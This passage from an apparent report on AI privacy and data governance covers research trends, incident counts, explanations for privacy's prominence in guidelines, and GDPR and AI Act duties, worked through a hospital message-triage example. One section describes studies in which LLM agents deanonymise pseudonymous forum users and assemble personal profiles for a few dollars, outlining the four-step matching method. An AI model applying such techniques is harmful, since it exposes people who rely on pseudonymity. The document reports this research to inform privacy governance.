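| Year | Privacy and data governance | All responsible-AI papers | Privacy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 39 | 329 | 12% |
| 2020 | 124 | 489 | 25% |
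| 2021 | 150 | 644 | 23% |
| 2022 | 92 | 696 | 13% |
| 2023 | 213 | 992 | 21% |
| 2024 | 186 | 1,278 | 15% |
| 2025 | 248 | 1,521 | 16% |

Privacy had its largest share in 2020. It hasn't always been the smallest topic, either: in 2023 it had one paper more than fairness.

Reuel notes that the totals probably underestimate work on AI privacy, because some of it appears at specialist conferences that the AI Index doesn't count, such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. If researchers moved their papers between these conferences and the ones it counts, the totals would change even if interest in privacy hadn't. Researchers also choose problems that they can solve and get funding for, so they may publish little on a topic they consider important.

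### What incident databases can show

A complete record of actual harms would be a better guide than opinions, but existing counts differ widely. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages, counted 435 in January 2026 alone.

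These totals cover every kind of incident, so they can't show a trend in privacy harms. Privacy incidents would also be hard to separate out, as two examples show. In one case from 2024, a Texas schoolboy used an app to make fake nude images of classmates, partly from photos in a private Instagram account. In a 2025 case, fake copies of a bankrupt retailer's website collected shoppers' payment details. An editor could reasonably file the first under harassment or privacy, and the second under fraud or privacy.

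The totals also depend on who notices and reports an incident. Stanford HAI says the AI Incident Database relies on human editors and favours English-language media and cases that attract attention. Many privacy harms attract no attention; a patient, for example, may never find out that their old message appeared in a reply to a stranger. Counts for past years also change as editors add older cases. The 2024 edition of the AI Index reported 123 incidents for 2023, but the next edition reported 233 for 2024 and called this a 56.4% increase, which means the 2023 count had grown to about 149.

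Asking organisations directly doesn't solve this. In both rounds of the McKinsey survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident. The 2025 Accenture survey lists privacy violations at 55%, just behind attacks on AI systems at 56%. The Accenture survey probably counted only organisations that had had an incident, since the two results are otherwise hard to reconcile. The 55% figure is also from a single year, so it doesn't show a trend.

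### Whether the measures agree

The measures all show that many people and organisations care about privacy, but their results differ on where it ranks and whether concern is growing. There is no strong reason to expect the rankings to match, because companies consider financial and legal risks, users compare two products, and researchers look for problems worth publishing on.

The measures show different trends, which is a bigger problem for the claim that privacy is rising. The best evidence for a rise is the Accenture survey, but privacy already ranked first there and most other risks rose too. In the McKinsey survey, privacy fell from joint third to fourth. Among the four research topics, it grew in 2025 but is still the smallest. None of the repeated measures shows privacy overtaking another concern and staying ahead. Stanford HAI concludes that the standardised data needed to track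 progress on privacy over time doesn't exist.

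## Why privacy gained weight, and what pulls the other way

The counts and surveys don't show privacy overtaking other principles, so some of its supposed rise may not have happened. Still, many early AI ethics guidelines included privacy, and people may have more reason to worry about it now. The main possible explanations are existing law, training on data from the web, the spread of chatbots and agents, broader headings in guidelines, and tools that can identify people from their writing.

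Timing helps to test these explanations. Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, reviewed 116 documents for the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. Almost 94% of the documents dated from 2016 or later, and the yearly number peaked in 2018. Privacy appeared in 74 of them (64%) and ranked fifth, as it had in their earlier review with Jobin. They finished collecting documents in early 2020, so nothing that began later can explain this result.

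### Existing law

Guideline writers could base privacy duties on existing law, whereas they had much less to draw on for explainability. By May 2018 the GDPR provided detailed rules, regulators in every EU country, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Privacy wasn't more common in guidelines from places with strong data-protection law, which suggests that this didn't make the difference. Ienca and Vayena compared documents from Council of Europe members, from observer countries such as the United States and Japan, and from the rest of the world, and found that privacy was among the principles that varied least between the three groups. Going by their country totals, the GDPR applied in the home countries of about nine in ten of the member-country documents. The United States, which had no general federal privacy law, produced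 about a quarter of all the documents.

This suggests that the GDPR is not the whole explanation, but law in general could still matter. Most countries now have some data-protection legislation, and the Council of Europe's data-protection treaty dates from 1981. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU, so an American company may well have had it in mind when writing its guidelines. Testing the influence of law would require guidelines from places without data-protection laws, and the review found very few.

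The guidelines' content gives the legal explanation some support. They often discussed privacy together with data protection and security, and they proposed clearer compliance rules and new laws, as well as technical measures and public education. The review also accepted documents by data-protection authorities, which would write about privacy no matter what AI was like.

Still, a law alone isn't enough to make a principle prominent. Environmental law is also old, detailed and backed by fines, yet only 20 of the 116 documents mentioned sustainability. Data-protection law probably had more influence because it was obviously relevant to AI systems, which run on data.

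### Training on data from the web

Large language and image models learn from huge collections of web pages and pictures. These include the names, opinions and faces of people who never agreed to their use for training, and models sometimes reproduce what they learned. If this explains why privacy gained weight, we would expect privacy to have become more prominent as these models spread after 2020, and guidelines to mention scraped data or what models retain.

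The early guidelines seem to have included privacy for reasons that predate AI. Ienca and Vayena found that most of them referred to privacy in general terms, without linking it to anything that AI in particular can do. There was also no agreement on whether AI raised privacy problems that other data-heavy technologies didn't.

Web-scale training may have added to the concern since then. The number of privacy papers at the six conferences that Stanford HAI tracks more than doubled in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. But it had dropped in 2022, which makes the rise look larger, and it fell again in 2024. A better test would be to compare what guidelines from before and after 2022 say about training data. If the newer ones were no more specific than the old, this explanation would be doubtful.

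Outsiders also can't easily check how much personal data a model has learned from. In an openness index reported by Stanford HAI, only two models, K2 Think and Olmo 3 32B Think, scored any points for disclosing their initial training data. That secrecy could worry people more about privacy, but it could just as well lead them to ask for transparency, which already ranks above privacy in most counts.

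### Confiding in chatbots and agents

People now give AI systems a great deal of personal information directly. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (reported in Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Asking for advice may matter most for privacy, because someone who wants help with an illness or a break-up has to describe it.

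Other surveys have similar findings. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), most young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults who are online make significant emotional or social use of AI. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) warns that details from different conversations may together reveal things that users don't expect.

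Agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, may also need access to mail and files. Google lets people connect Gmail to its AI search, though it says its Gemini model doesn't learn directly from the inbox (Hively, 2026, *Gemini could be poking through your emails*). In October 2026, Google clarified that it could use information people share through such connections to personalise advertising (Slashdot, 2026, *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search...*).

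All this shows that more is at stake, but not that people are more worried. The Gallup figures describe what young people do with AI, and someone who tells a chatbot about their health may not mind sharing it. Some users want agents to have easier access to data. When Google announced new controls on how AI assistants reach Gmail in November 2026, business customers and developers complained that the controls could make agents harder to build, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*.

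Two repeated surveys offer no evidence that concern about privacy rose as chatbot use grew, which we would expect if chatbots had raised it. The Ipsos polls found almost no change in trust from 2023 to 2025, and fewer businesses in the McKinsey survey called privacy a relevant risk in the second round than in the first. A survey that followed the same people and asked both what they tell chatbots and how much they worry about privacy would be more convincing than either.

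### Broader headings

The EU's Expert Group put privacy and data governance under one heading, and other guidelines pair privacy with security. A broader heading is easier to satisfy. If the hospital corrected the urgency labels in its message archive, it could report progress on "privacy and data governance" without protecting any patient's privacy.

On this explanation, privacy should rank higher where the heading is broader, even if nobody cares about it more. The figures from Ienca and Vayena show how large the effect could be. They counted security under "non-maleficence", which appeared in 84 documents. Merging that category with privacy would give a total of between 84 and 116 documents:

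- If all 74 documents that mention privacy also mention non-maleficence, the merged category appears in 84 (72%).
- If the two overlap as little as possible, it appears in all 116, because 74 and 84 add up to more than 116.

Transparency appeared in 101 documents and fairness in 97, so the merged category would rank between first and third instead of fifth. Merging privacy with security alone would have a smaller effect, because non-maleficence also covers safety and harm in general.

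The two business surveys fit this pattern. Privacy came first in the Accenture survey, which had the broader category, and third or fourth in the McKinsey survey. But a broad heading doesn't guarantee a high rank, since "privacy and data governance" is the smallest of the four research topics. Merging also can't explain why most guidelines mention privacy, because Ienca and Vayena got their 64% after counting security and consent under other headings.

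### Identifying people from their writing

People who post under a pseudonym have mostly been safe because identifying them took a skilled investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have changed that.

The researchers started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they already knew who each user was. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An AI agent then searched the web for the person behind the summary. It identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. In nearly all the other cases it gave no name. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

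The researchers also built a method for searching many accounts at once:

1. A model extracts telling details from someone's posts, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Software turns the details into numbers and finds the profiles that are most similar.
3. A model compares the closest candidates and either picks one or gives up.
4. The model rates its confidence, and the researchers discard any match below a chosen threshold.

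In one test, the researchers looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With a threshold strict enough that 99% of the matches were correct, their method found 45.1% of the people. An older technique, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

People who write more are easier to identify. In a test on Reddit users who discuss films, researchers split each person's posts into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

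These rates are probably too high for people who are trying to hide, which someone who links to their LinkedIn page isn't doing. Everyone in the main tests also had an account to find, which a real attacker couldn't count on. The one test on people whose identities really were hidden was small. The agent tried 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists and, in the researchers' judgement, identified 9 of the scientists. The models have lowered the cost of identifying people, but Lermen and colleagues don't claim that they notice things a good investigator would miss.

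In a related experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Profiling for Pennies*, 2026) built a tool that takes a few basic facts about someone, typically a name and an employer or university, and assembles a profile from public sources. More than 90% of the facts it found were accurate, and each profile took less than ten minutes and cost under $3. Some of the facts weren't in any single source. For example, an agent could work out who wrote a post about a first accepted paper by combining the post with the poster's city and a public list of accepted papers.

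The GDPR covers people who can be identified indirectly as well as directly, so Chen and colleagues aren't quite right to argue that laws such as the GDPR still depend on explicit identifiers. Under its recital 26, the test of whether someone is identifiable should take account of the cost and time needed to identify them and the technology available. More text may therefore count as personal data as identification gets cheaper.

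These experiments date from 2026, so they can't explain guidelines written in 2018. But experts knew about the general problem much earlier, from work such as Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender could single out 87% of Americans. Such work may have influenced some guideline authors, but if it had influenced many, their documents would presumably discuss inference instead of treating privacy in general terms.

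### Which explanations fit the evidence

Existing law is the best-supported explanation for privacy's prominence in the early guidelines. The law was already in place, authors often linked privacy to data protection, and it would explain why they said so little about AI itself. But the evidence is circumstantial, and since there was no difference between Europe and elsewhere, general familiarity with privacy may have mattered more than the GDPR. Broader headings explain some of privacy's high rankings but not its presence in most guidelines.

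Web-scale training, chatbots and tools that easily identify people mostly came too late to explain why early guidelines emphasized privacy, but they are reasons to worry about it now. The evidence is strongest for the identification tools, because researchers have measured what they can do. However, no repeated survey shows that these tools have made people more worried.

### What competes with privacy

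Organisations have limited time and money for managing AI risks, and they have recently put more of these resources into accuracy and security. Stanford HAI reports that between the two rounds of the McKinsey survey, the share of organisations working to reduce inaccuracy rose by 16 points to 71%, and the share working on cybersecurity rose by 8 points to 61%. The share working on privacy fell by 2 points. Several governments have also set up institutes to test the safety of advanced AI.

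Security measures often protect privacy too, since a stolen archive compromises both, but protecting privacy can make a model less accurate. Differential privacy, for example, protects people in the training data by adding random noise during training, which limits how much any one record can affect the model. Stanford HAI describes a study by Wasif and colleagues (2025) of institutions that train a shared model without exchanging their data. In a scenario with brain scans from Alzheimer's patients, stronger privacy protection cut accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. Hospitals with less data did worse, and their missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%. Methods based on encryption were fairer to these hospitals but needed two to three times as much computing power. A hospital without that computing power might reasonably accept weaker privacy protection to catch more cases of the disease.

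Governments want to make data easier to use for AI, for example through the proposed changes to the GDPR. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems warns that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use". The United States has also moved towards lighter regulation and declined to sign the declaration at the 2025 AI summit in France.

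If the EU relaxes its privacy rules and new European guidelines still mention privacy as often as before, the law probably did less to make privacy prominent than it seems to have. Looser rules wouldn't prove that the public cares less about privacy, and they might even make people more concerned.

### Importance or convenience

A sceptic could say that privacy is prominent because lawyers know it well and it is easy to endorse. Most organisations already have a privacy policy, and a company can promise to respect privacy without changing its product. *Ethics Without Teeth?* quotes a critic who considers AI principles in general "meaningless", "isolated" and "toothless", because people can't agree on what the principles mean, the industry largely overlooks ethics, and nothing happens to those who ignore the principles. Ienca and Vayena also warn that companies may promote self-regulation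 to avoid binding rules.

Chen and colleagues reviewed ten large social media platforms and apps and found that they paid plenty of attention to procedure but offered little protection against the kind of profiling the researchers had tested. Half of the platforms explicitly used language models to draw inferences from people's posts.

Two findings don't fit the sceptical view so well. The early guidelines were vague about other principles as well as privacy. They rarely defined responsibility or doing good, and they didn't define dignity. Companies also mentioned privacy much less than governments did in Zeng's keyword count, though they should be especially keen to endorse it if it is popular because it demands little. Perhaps it demands a lot from businesses that depend on personal data.

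The main reply to the sceptic is that enforceability is a good reason to give a principle priority. *Ethics Without Teeth?* points out that a principle such as fairness could appear in every country's declaration and still have no enforcement mechanism. Privacy has one where the GDPR applies. A patient who objects to the hospital's use of her messages can complain to a regulator, but it would be harder for her to bring a complaint that the hospital had shown too little solidarity.

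Organisations also seem more likely to act on privacy than on some other principles. In the second McKinsey round, about 81% of those who considered privacy a relevant risk were working to reduce it, compared with 73% for fairness and 64% for explainability. These figures assume that everyone working to reduce a risk also considered it relevant. The law may be part of the reason organisations act, but it can't be the only one, since the figure for inaccuracy was 96%. That is probably because mistakes cost companies money even without regulation.

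Enforceability is a good reason to make full use of privacy law, but a weaker reason to rank privacy above safety or accuracy. The areas where an organisation can be held to account may not be those where it could do the most harm. If the hospital's system puts an urgent message at the bottom of the queue, a patient could die, which would be worse than most privacy breaches even if the regulator only ever asked about data. Legislators can also make other duties enforceable, as the AI Act sets out to do for accuracy in high-risk systems.

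The sceptic also separates importance from convenience too sharply. Lawyers are familiar with privacy because parliaments passed laws about it, largely because people objected to what governments and companies were doing with their records.

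## What guidelines, standards and laws ask for at each stage

Of the eight main texts on data governance for AI, only the GDPR and the AI Act are law. The other six are voluntary, though some cover retiring a system more fully than the AI Act does. An organisation in the EU has to start from the two laws and can use the rest to fill gaps.

### Who has to follow each text

The GDPR binds controllers and processors whenever they handle personal data, with or without AI, while the AI Act binds mainly providers and deployers. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk, from banned practices down to minimal risk. Most of the Act's rules on data apply only to "high-risk" systems, the level just below banned practices. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if they sell their systems there or people in the EU use the output. It leaves the GDPR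 in force, so an organisation that complies with one law may still be breaking the other.

Under the OECD's AI principles, everyone with an active part in an AI system's life should manage risks in each phase and keep datasets traceable. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is addressed mostly to states and recommends, for example, national data strategies that include continual checks on the quality of training data. A hospital could follow the OECD's advice directly, but most of UNESCO's advice would apply to it only through national policy.

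The EU's Expert Group turned its seven requirements into a questionnaire, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2020). The section on privacy and data governance asks developers whether they limit and log access to data, and whether they have built people's rights to object and to erasure into the system. The list notes that the GDPR already requires some of these steps.

NIST and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC focus on how an organisation runs itself. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for a management system, which an outside auditor can certify. It lists controls for acquiring data, checking its quality, recording its provenance and preparing it. An organisation may leave out a control if it explains why. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers dataset quality.

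A voluntary standard can become binding through a contract, for instance if the hospital buys only from suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But the certificate wouldn't prove that a supplier complies with the AI Act. Only harmonised European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

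### Duties by stage

The table lists legal duties in plain text, with the party that must carry them out, and voluntary advice in italics. The AI Act entries concern high-risk systems, and most don't apply yet.

| Stage | Lawfulness | Quality | Integrity | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | GDPR, controller: fix the purpose; assess the impact if the risk is high | AI Act, provider: work out what data the system needs and whether it is available | GDPR, controller: build protection into the design | GDPR, controller: sign a contract with each processor |
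| Data collection | GDPR, controller: have a lawful basis; inform people | AI Act, provider: record where data came from; look for gaps and bias | GDPR, controller and processor: keep data secure. *ISO/IEC 42001: record provenance* | GDPR, controller: limit access by default |
| Training | GDPR, controller: check that the new use fits the original purpose; use no more data than necessary | AI Act, provider: use relevant and representative data | AI Act, provider: guard against tampering with training data | GDPR, controller and processor: make sure staff act only on instructions |
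| Testing | GDPR, controller: have a lawful basis for test data too | AI Act, provider: test accuracy against measures set in advance | AI Act, provider: test resistance to errors and attacks | AI Act, whoever checks for bias: restrict and document access to special-category data |
| Use | GDPR, controller: answer people's requests about their data | AI Act, deployer: feed in relevant data, where it controls the input | AI Act, deployer: keep logs for at least six months | GDPR, controller and processor: limit who can see the data. *Assessment List: log access* |
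| Change | GDPR, controller: review the impact assessment if the risk changes | AI Act, provider: repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification | *NIST: manage changes and monitor pre-trained models* | No specific duty |
| Retirement | GDPR, controller: erase or anonymise data that it no longer needs | No specific duty | AI Act, provider: keep technical documents for ten years. *NIST: have a procedure for safe shutdown* | GDPR, processor: return or delete data when the contract ends |

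The texts differ partly because they apply to different things. The GDPR applies to the handling of personal data, the AI Act to systems and models, and ISO/IEC 5259 to datasets. If the hospital trained a system only on anonymous bed-occupancy figures, the GDPR wouldn't cover those figures, but the AI Act's quality rules still could.

They also give access different weight. Access is one of the three parts of the Expert Group's requirement, but the AI Act's most detailed access rules apply only when an organisation uses special-category data to find and correct bias. The organisation must restrict and document access, share the data with nobody else, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

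### Thin coverage of use, change and retirement

Most of the detail in these texts concerns building a system. The GDPR still applies in full once the system is in use, but its rules are general. None of the eight texts specifically covers a model that looks up a patient's live record while drafting a reply, so the hospital will have to work out for itself which records the model may open and for how long.

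The rules on changing an AI system use terms that are hard to apply. Suppose the hospital retrains its model every three months on 10,000 new messages. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) only after a "substantial modification", but it sets no threshold for this in number of messages or loss of accuracy. The hospital can reduce the uncertainty by deciding in advance which changes it expects to make and what results would make it stop.

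Retirement gets the least attention of any stage. UNESCO's definition of the lifecycle extends to "disassembly and termination", but its recommendations say little about what to do with the data at that point. NIST advises organisations to have a procedure for phasing systems out safely. The GDPR has no rule specifically for a model that may retain content from messages the hospital has to erase.

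### The AI Act's dates after the July 2026 amendments

Duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them with less than a week to spare, since it entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes. The timetable now runs as follows:

- 2 February 2025: the first bans and the Act's definitions.
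- 2 August 2025: rules for providers of general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2026: most remaining rules, apart from those for high-risk systems.
- 2 December 2026: new bans on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.
- 2 December 2027: duties for high-risk systems with a use listed in Annex III, 16 months later than planned.
- 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later than planned.
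- 2 August 2030: the deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

Legislators said the delay was due to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. The Commission had asked for standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and the European standards bodies missed both dates. The European Parliament's researchers found that only one standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. If the rest are late again, providers will face the same problem in 2027.

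Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly gave Brussels more time. She is largely right about data, because the quality criteria for training data are almost unchanged. But she goes too far in calling the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the amendments introduced new bans, more precise duties for suppliers to help their customers, and fines for suppliers who don't. They also let many more organisations use special-category data to check for bias.

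The exemption for older systems may matter more to the hospital than the delay. A high-risk system already in service when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it's intended for public authorities. If the hospital's system has a use listed in Annex III, a private hospital group that launches it in November 2027 could avoid obligations that would apply if it launched the same system in January 2028. The exemption rewards early launches and discourages redesigns, including some that would make a system safer. The GDPR has no such exemption, so launching early would do little to reduce the hospital's privacy obligations.

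### Whether the hospital's system is high-risk

A system is high-risk under the AI Act if its use is listed in Annex III. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment.

Annex III includes emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give as examples software that prioritises patients in an emergency department and a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to an emergency mental-health service. Software that schedules medical appointments is outside the category. The hospital's system falls in between, because patients send their messages to ordinary clinics but some will describe emergencies, which the system is meant to find. The hospital would be wise to treat it as high-risk.

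Another entry on the list, on access to essential public services, could lead to the same conclusion. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of draft examples, includes a system that local authorities use to ration home-care hours. A system that ranks patients' messages by urgency would look rather similar if a public hospital offered appointments only to patients whose messages ranked as urgent.

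Having staff approve every ranking wouldn't change the classification. The European Commission's draft requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and an organisation can't use that oversight to avoid the high-risk category. The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, but not if they profile people. Estimating how urgently someone needs care from what they write about their health is probably profiling. The hospital could instead separate the reply-drafting tool from the ranking tool. This might keep the drafting tool out of the high-risk category, but only if that tool were independent and had no influence on the ranking.

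The system may also be a medical device, since it gives staff information for clinical decisions. The draft guidelines are unclear on whether a triage tool of this kind is high-risk under both the product rules and the Annex III list. One sentence says that such tools are "also" high-risk as products, but the next applies the Annex III list where the product rules don't apply. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reads the draft as a "clear statement" that both apply. The amended Act supports that reading, because it sets out which assessment procedure to follow when a system falls under both.

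The answer changes the hospital's deadline by eight months and may decide whether the hospital has to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Under EU medical-device law, some devices that hospitals make for their own use do not need outside assessment, which could leave only the Annex III ground.

### A purpose that someone can test

The hospital's first planning task is to write down what the system is for. "Improving patient care with AI" is too broad, because almost any use of data would fit it. With that purpose, nobody could say which data the system didn't need, or whether it had failed.

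A better version would be "Sort messages to our outpatient clinics into three levels of urgency, and draft replies that staff approve before sending. Do not diagnose, recommend treatment or assess staff." The hospital can add a target, such as giving the top urgency level to at least 95% of the messages that two nurses independently call urgent. Someone can now object that the system doesn't need patients' billing records, and testers know what to measure.

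The hospital should list training as a separate purpose from care, with its own lawful basis.

A precise purpose also matters for classification. Osborne Clarke points out that under the draft guidelines, all of a system's documentation, including marketing materials, counts as evidence of its intended purpose. If a supplier's brochure promises to "spot emergencies", the product could therefore be classified as high-risk even if its engineers thought they were building a scheduling tool.

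### Naming the controller, processor, provider and deployer

If the hospital group, the controller in the example, consists of several companies, it has to establish which of them decides about the data. Two companies that decide together are joint controllers and must agree on who does what, such as who answers a patient who asks for her data.

If the cloud company's terms let it use the messages to improve its own products, and it does so, it becomes a controller for that use, even if the contract calls it a processor. The hospital then needs a lawful basis for giving it the data.

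The company that made the original model is a provider of a general-purpose AI model. If the hospital downloads the model and runs it elsewhere, that company never receives the messages, so it is neither controller nor processor for them. If the hospital sends messages to the company's servers, the company will also need a processor contract.

Under the AI Act, the hospital is both provider and deployer of the finished system, since it develops the system for its own use and uses it. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model doesn't by itself make the hospital the provider of such a model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that the fine-tuning would normally have to use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The hospital's fine-tuning should fall far below that threshold, since its archive holds 30 million words if the average message has 150, while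 large models train on trillions.

An organisation that buys an AI system can become its provider by changing the system's purpose to a high-risk one. If the hospital had bought an appointment scheduler and used it to rank emergencies, it would have taken on the provider's duties. The original provider would then have to supply technical documentation, explain the known limitations and failure modes, and give the hospital access for testing. But the European Union's amended text releases the original provider from these duties if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Buyers should check the terms for such a restriction before they sign.

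### The hospital's data map

A data map shows what data a project uses, where it comes from, who can access it and what eventually happens to it. Article 30 of the GDPR requires most organisations to keep a record of their processing. That record is a good starting point for the map, but it doesn't have to list each training copy or the model itself, so the hospital needs to add them.

| Data | Source and content | Purpose | Location and access | End |
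|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message archive | 200,000 messages from 50,000 patients | Care | Hospital records system; clinic staff | When the legal retention period for medical records ends |
| Training copy | 180,000 messages from 45,000 patients, with codes instead of names | Fine-tuning | Cloud company; four engineers | Deletion after final tests |
| Test set | 20,000 messages from the other 5,000 patients, also coded | Checking rankings and drafts | Cloud company; two testers | Yearly review |
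| Urgency labels | Added by clinic staff over several years | Fine-tuning and testing | Stored with both sets | Same as the messages |
| Code key | Links codes to patients | Correcting errors; answering requests | Hospital only; two people | Deletion when no coded copy remains |
| Original model | Supplier; training data largely unknown | Starting point for fine-tuning | Cloud company; engineers | When the hospital replaces it |
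| Fine-tuned model | May have retained parts of messages | Sorting and drafting | Cloud company; used by clinic staff | Not yet decided |
| Current records | Record of the patient who is writing | Drafting a reply | Hospital records system; read-only for the AI system | Stay in the records system |
| New messages, drafts and logs | Patients, staff and the system | Care; monitoring | Hospital and cloud company; clinic staff and two auditors | At least six months for logs |

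The map shows that patients' words could end up in five places besides the archive: the training copy, the test set, the fine-tuned model, the drafts and the logs. If a patient asks the hospital to delete an old message, staff will have to consider all of them. The entry "Not yet decided" is also useful, because it shows that someone still has to decide when to retire the model.

The project affects more people than just the patients. If one message in ten mentions a relative or a member of staff, 20,000 messages contain data about someone other than the writer. Those people also have rights, and most won't know the archive exists.

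It's easy to leave the training copy off the map because it has no names, but pseudonymised messages are still personal data.

### When the GDPR requires an impact assessment

Controllers must assess the impact of processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Article 35 of the GDPR names three cases in particular:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects;
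- large-scale use of special-category data or data about criminal convictions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places.

The hospital clearly falls under the second of these, because it plans to use health messages from 50,000 people. For less obvious cases, the EU's data-protection authorities listed nine criteria in their *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2017) and advised that a project meeting two of them will usually need an assessment. The hospital's project meets at least five, because it would score people, use sensitive data, work on a large scale, involve vulnerable people and apply new technology.

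The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. The hospital must ask its data-protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, seek the views of patients or their representatives. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the hospital must consult the regulator, which has eight weeks to respond and can take six more for a complicated case.

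The assessment should quantify risks where it can. Suppose the clinics receive 300 messages a day and 2% of them, or six, are urgent. A system that finds 95% of the urgent messages would miss 0.3 a day, or about 110 a year. That target looks seriously dangerous unless staff also read every message ranked as less urgent before the end of the day. The hospital could then decide whether the system would still save enough time to be worth using.

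Organisations often start the assessment too late. The GDPR requires it before processing begins, which for the hospital means before engineers copy the archive for training. An assessment written just before launch can still improve how the system is used, but by then the model has been trained on the messages, and managers will be reluctant to discard it.

### How the fundamental-rights assessment differs

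The AI Act requires its own assessment before an organisation first uses certain high-risk systems. Article 27, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies this duty to deployers that are public bodies or private organisations providing public services. Banks and insurers must also carry out the assessment when they use AI for credit scoring or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

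| | GDPR impact assessment | AI Act fundamental-rights assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any controller | Mainly public bodies and providers of public services, as deployers |
| Trigger | Likely high risk from processing personal data | Use of a high-risk system with a listed use, except in critical infrastructure |
| When | Before the processing, including training | Before first use |
| Main contents | Necessity, risks to people, protective measures | How and how often the system will run, groups affected, harms, human oversight, complaints |
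| Regulator | Consulted if a high risk remains | Normally notified of the results every time |
| Applies | Since May 2018 | From 2 December 2027 |

The GDPR's and the AI Act's assessments differ less in subject than their names suggest. The GDPR's covers risks to all of people's rights and freedoms, so a thorough one would already cover whether patients who write in a second language are ranked too low. The AI Act explicitly requires deployers to consider affected groups. It also requires them to report the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in each country (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 27*).

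The July 2026 amendments let deployers copy relevant parts of the GDPR assessment into the new one or refer to them. The hospital can sensibly write one document with two parts, as long as it completes the data-protection part before training. It may find little guidance from similar organisations. The EU's rights agency interviewed developers, vendors and users of high-risk AI for a report in January 2026, but *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) lists the fields covered as education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits, which do not include health care.

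The duty to do a fundamental-rights assessment covers only systems with a listed use, so a medical device that is high-risk solely as a product doesn't need one. If a system could be high-risk on only one of these two grounds, a simple triage tool would need an assessment, but a more ambitious tool that also gave clinical advice might not. It's hard to see why patients should get less protection when the system is more powerful. The hospital could avoid the problem by doing the assessment anyway, which would add little work because most of it overlaps with what the GDPR requires.

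### A supplier's model with undocumented data

The entry "training data largely unknown" on the hospital's map is probably the hardest to fix. Providers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to do so for models that were already on the market by then. The summary describes broad types of data and main sources, so the hospital can't use it to find out, for example, whether the model was trained on leaked medical records.

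The hospital can ask the supplier for more, such as which sources it excluded, how it removed personal data and what tests it ran for leaks. The amended AI Act will strengthen the hospital's position once the high-risk duties begin. A provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must then set out in writing what information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Until the duties begin, the hospital has to negotiate these terms itself, and it has most influence before it signs the contract.

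If the supplier won't answer, the hospital should record the gap as a risk in its impact assessment and compare other models. A slightly less capable model with documented data may be the better choice for sorting messages. If the hospital still prefers the undocumented model, a named manager should sign off on the reasons, because a regulator may later ask what the hospital knew when it chose.

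## Finding a lawful ground for collecting data and training

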